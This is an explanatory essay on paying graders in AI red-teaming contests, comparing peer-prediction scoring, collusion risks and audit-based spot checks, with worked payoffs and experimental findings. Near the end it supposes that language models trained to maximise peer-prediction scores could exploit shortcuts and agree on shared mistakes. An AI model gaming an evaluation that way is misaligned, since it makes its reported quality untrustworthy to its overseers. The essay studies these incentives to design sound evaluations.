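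Shnayder and colleagues' solution is to count two grades as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. A 3 and a 4 might then match, while a 1 and a 5 would not. They proved that no strategy earns more on average than honesty, and that ignoring the work still earns zero.

### How contests break the assumptions

These guarantees assume that graders gain nothing from their verdicts except the payment for grading. Contestants who rate their own attempts clearly do.

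In the example, altering 30% of "failure" judgements changes 22% of all verdicts and lowers the score by 0.061 points per attempt, or about 0.28 points per changed verdict. If a false success can win $50, a point must be worth at least $181 for honest reporting to pay more. Honest participants then earn an average of $37 per attempt, or $370,000 for 10,000 attempts, compared with $100,000 in prizes for the 2,000 real successes. Someone just below a leaderboard cut-off, for whom another success is worth $300, would need payments six times as high.

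Miller and colleagues suggest increasing payments in this way to overcome a conflict of interest. The organiser could reduce the cost by subtracting a constant from every payment, but unlucky participants would then owe money.

Rivals have the opposite incentive. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey, notes that peer prediction usually deals with things unrelated to the people reporting, such as the quality of a product. But when contestants grade each other, one can move up by rejecting another's success. A grader who does this loses 0.79 points per changed verdict, more than for inflating, because "success" verdicts are rarer and therefore more informative. The lie is still worthwhile if those points are worth less than the prize the grader would lose by being honest.

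The payment scheme assumes that graders don't coordinate, but friends might. Suppose two friends agree to call an attempt a success whenever its identification number is even. They agree on every shared attempt and on half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 0.5 points per shared attempt, more than twice what honest graders earn. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that graders don't know who else is grading the same attempt. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each grader's partner at random after the verdicts arrive, and looking for suspicious patterns. This makes private deals harder, but graders could still collude by following a rule that everyone knows.

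Attackers also know things that other graders don't. An attacker may know that a convincing chemical recipe came from a novel, while the other graders see only a detailed answer. If they are likely to call it a success, peer prediction pays the attacker to agree with them. An attacker who recognises a subtle insult in a regional dialect may likewise earn more by calling the reply harmless if the other graders are likely to miss the insult. Such private knowledge breaks the assumption that a grader's verdict alone tells the organiser what that grader expects others to say. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for the extra information separately, but a contestant might lie about that too.

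Even neutral graders can report a success with different levels of confidence. One may be 55% sure that an attack worked and another 95% sure, yet both say "yes". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, studied graders who receive a signal on a continuous scale and say "yes" above some threshold. For several well-known payment rules, most of the equilibria from the simpler yes-or-no model disappeared. Graders might therefore move their thresholds to earn more, even if the organiser had told them which threshold to use. The researchers also designed a payment rule with more stable thresholds.

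Honest people may also find the payments unfair. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) argues that fairness can matter as much as incentives. In the example, a grader who inflates 30% of failures would outscore an honest grader about a third of the time over 20 shared attempts. The original guarantee assumes that every point is worth the same, so it no longer holds if the organiser gives a bonus only to the top scorers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for scoring rules that avoid this problem by giving honest graders a better chance of reaching any given score.

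### Using spot checks to make lying unprofitable

An organiser who can check some claims doesn't have to rely on other participants' opinions. Suppose a participant knows that a claim is false. It earns a gain *g* if nobody checks it. If an expert does, the participant loses that gain and pays a further penalty *f*. With an audit probability *a*, the expected profit is:

(1 − *a*)*g* − *af*

The false claim becomes unprofitable when:

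*a* > *g* / (*g* + *f*)

| Gain from a false claim | Penalty if an audit finds it | Audit probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | 100% |
| $50 | $5 | 91% |
| $50 | $50 | 50% |
| $50 | $450 | 10% |
| $300 | $450 | 40% |

Here experts check only some claims, unlike in the earlier calculations about penalties for rejected claims. A small deduction that works when experts check every claim does very little when they check one in ten.

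Organisers can rarely fine participants, but they can withhold winnings they haven't yet paid out. Someone owed $450 risks losing it by making one false claim, while a newcomer has no winnings to lose. The organiser could therefore hold all payments until the audits are finished and check more of the newcomers' claims.

If experts miss 10% of the false claims they check, the 10% audit probability in the table has to rise to about 11%. If they wrongly reject 5% of the real successes they check, honest participants lose an average of $2.50 per claim under the same scheme (10% × 5% × $500). Participants should be able to appeal before losing hundreds of dollars, and the rules need to distinguish a clearly false claim from a reasonable disagreement.

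The same approach can motivate graders to read carefully. Suppose reading an attempt carefully takes effort that a grader values at $1, and the organiser sometimes compares the grader's verdict with an expert's. The organiser pays $50 if their verdicts on the same attempt agree and deducts $50 if their verdicts on unrelated attempts agree. If the expert is also 90% accurate, careful grading earns an average of $10.24 per check, while grading without reading earns nothing. The effort is worthwhile if the organiser checks more than about 10% of verdicts (1/10.24). The organiser can pay a flat fee for the unchecked verdicts.

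### Can peer prediction make spot checks worse?

The organiser can pay a flat fee for the other 90% of verdicts. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that paying by peer prediction instead can increase the number of checks needed.

Gao and colleagues proved that no payment rule of the general kind they studied can guarantee that honesty pays better than every shortcut. Their proof depends on shortcuts that every grader can see. Students grading essays can see length and spelling mistakes without judging the argument, and contest graders can see whether a model's reply is long. If the contest graders all call long replies successes, they will agree with each other without working out whether the attacks worked. A payment rule based only on their verdicts can't distinguish this agreement from honest agreement.

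Take the graders from the previous example, and suppose that the organiser pays for unchecked verdicts by peer prediction at $5 a point. Half of all replies are long, and length has nothing to do with success. On unchecked attempts:

- if everyone is honest, each earns an average of $1.02, which barely covers the $1 of effort
- if everyone judges by length, each earns $2.50 with no effort
- if one grader is honest while the others judge by length, that grader earns nothing on average

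Spot checks now have to make up for the effort and for the $2.50 that an honest grader gives up by leaving the group. With an audit probability *a*, that requires:

10.24*a* − 1 > 2.50(1 − *a*)

The organiser therefore has to check more than 27% of verdicts, compared with 10% when unchecked verdicts earn a flat fee. About 21% must be checked even to make honesty more profitable for the whole group than judging by length.

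Flat fees also give a stronger guarantee than peer prediction. A grader who might face an expert check does best by being honest whatever the other graders do, while under peer prediction the best choice depends on what the others do.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, say their results "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest number of checks that makes honesty the best choice, and didn't count the cost of the payments. Xu and colleagues instead ask how much money it takes to get a given level of effort when payments can't fall below zero. That restriction rules out the very large penalties that let an organiser check only a few verdicts.

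By that measure, peer prediction can do well. In earlier simulations by two of the same researchers, it detected changes in effort about as well as spot checks on 20% of tasks when graders were already making a reasonable effort. But Xu and colleagues assume that people truthfully report whatever they see. Their reply therefore applies to graders who might be lazy, but it has little bearing on contestants who claim success when they know an attempt failed.

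Shnayder and colleagues accept that shortcuts are a problem, but point out that honesty earns the most points when the intended judgement produces more agreement beyond chance than any shortcut. The example doesn't meet that condition, since honesty earns 0.205 points and judging by length earns 0.5. The condition could be met if successes were common, graders were very accurate and no obvious feature divided the attempts evenly.

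Dasgupta and Ghosh had argued that checking a random sample of verdicts was too wasteful to provide good incentives at scale, though they left out the formal proof. They also showed that, under their own method, if graders have no shortcuts, even a small chance of each task going to a trusted grader makes honest effort essentially the only equilibrium. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether graders can coordinate on something other than the truth. In a contest they usually can, because they all see the same prompts and replies.

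A compromise is to arrange graders in layers, as de Alfaro and colleagues proposed in 2015. Experts check the top layer, whose members then serve as the standard for the layer below, and so on. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the top graders have a strong enough incentive. But graders have to know which layer they are in, and that would make it obvious to colluders whom to target.

### Tests with people

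The experimental results are mixed. In 2014, Alice Gao and three other researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to play a repeated reporting game under a peer-prediction rule. Worryingly, the rule made players less honest. They learned to coordinate on answers that revealed nothing, whereas most players were honest when their pay didn't depend on other people's reports.

Another 2014 study, by Faltings and colleagues, found no such problem. Shnayder and colleagues point out that it gave participants many possible answers, which made coordination harder. Red-team verdicts usually have only two possible answers, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to a contest.

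Evidence for Prelec's method is more encouraging. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people whether they recognised items such as brand names, a third of which the researchers had invented. People paid by this method claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate. That situation resembles a contest in which false claims can win money. But whether someone recognises a name is a simple question, and respondents weren't competing for a place on a leaderboard.

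Lehmann describes a larger randomised trial of a related method called reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and randomly assigned them to one of three payment schemes. They simply asked the first group for forecasts, paid the second for accuracy once the outcome was known, and paid the third for predicting what a team of expert forecasters would say. The third group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than the first group's.

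However, the people in that third group were predicting a separate team, not each other, and that team's members were paid for matching real outcomes. The result therefore supports comparing graders with trusted experts at least as much as comparing graders with one another.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. Most are so complicated that respondents can't tell how their answers affect their pay. A participant who doesn't understand why honesty pays may look for a trick instead. Spot checks are much easier to explain: "We will check one claim in ten, and you will lose your winnings if you made it up."

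Spot checks also have a longer record in classrooms. Gao and colleagues describe a system in which students graded each other's work and teaching assistants checked some of the grades. Students earned marks for agreeing with the assistants, and a fixed mark when nobody checked. The system worked well over three years in a large class, although the paper doesn't report a comparison with peer prediction. Students also had less reason to inflate their reports than red teaming contestants, who might win thousands of dollars.

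### Language models and red teaming

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied peer prediction to language models, using it to evaluate answers from three Llama 3.1 models of different sizes, with a small Mistral model as the only expert. Across 85 subjects, larger models received higher scores on average, and scores tended to be higher in subjects where answers were more accurate. This suggests that a weak model can help identify better answers from stronger ones.

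But the paper uses size partly as a stand-in for the quality of the models' reasoning, and nobody had trained these 2024 models to maximise their peer-prediction scores. A model trained to do so might discover shortcuts like those Gao and colleagues described. Models would also earn points for agreeing on shared mistakes.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory, shows how such a scheme can go wrong. One of its AI-assisted methods tried to design a peer-prediction payment for honest grading, but the method's internal reviewer rejected the design because the part of the score meant to reward honesty did not depend on what the grader had seen. A grader who always gave the same mark would have done at least as well as an honest one.

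No red-teaming contest appears to have published results from paying people by peer prediction. It would probably be safer to try it first on paid graders than on contestants, because graders have no stake in who wins. Prelec's method could reasonably be tried on claims about stereotypes, since experts can't always provide a correct answer. The organiser could pay a random half of the graders a flat fee and the rest by peer prediction, then compare the two groups on hidden gold items. This would show whether peer prediction had led graders to judge replies by their length.
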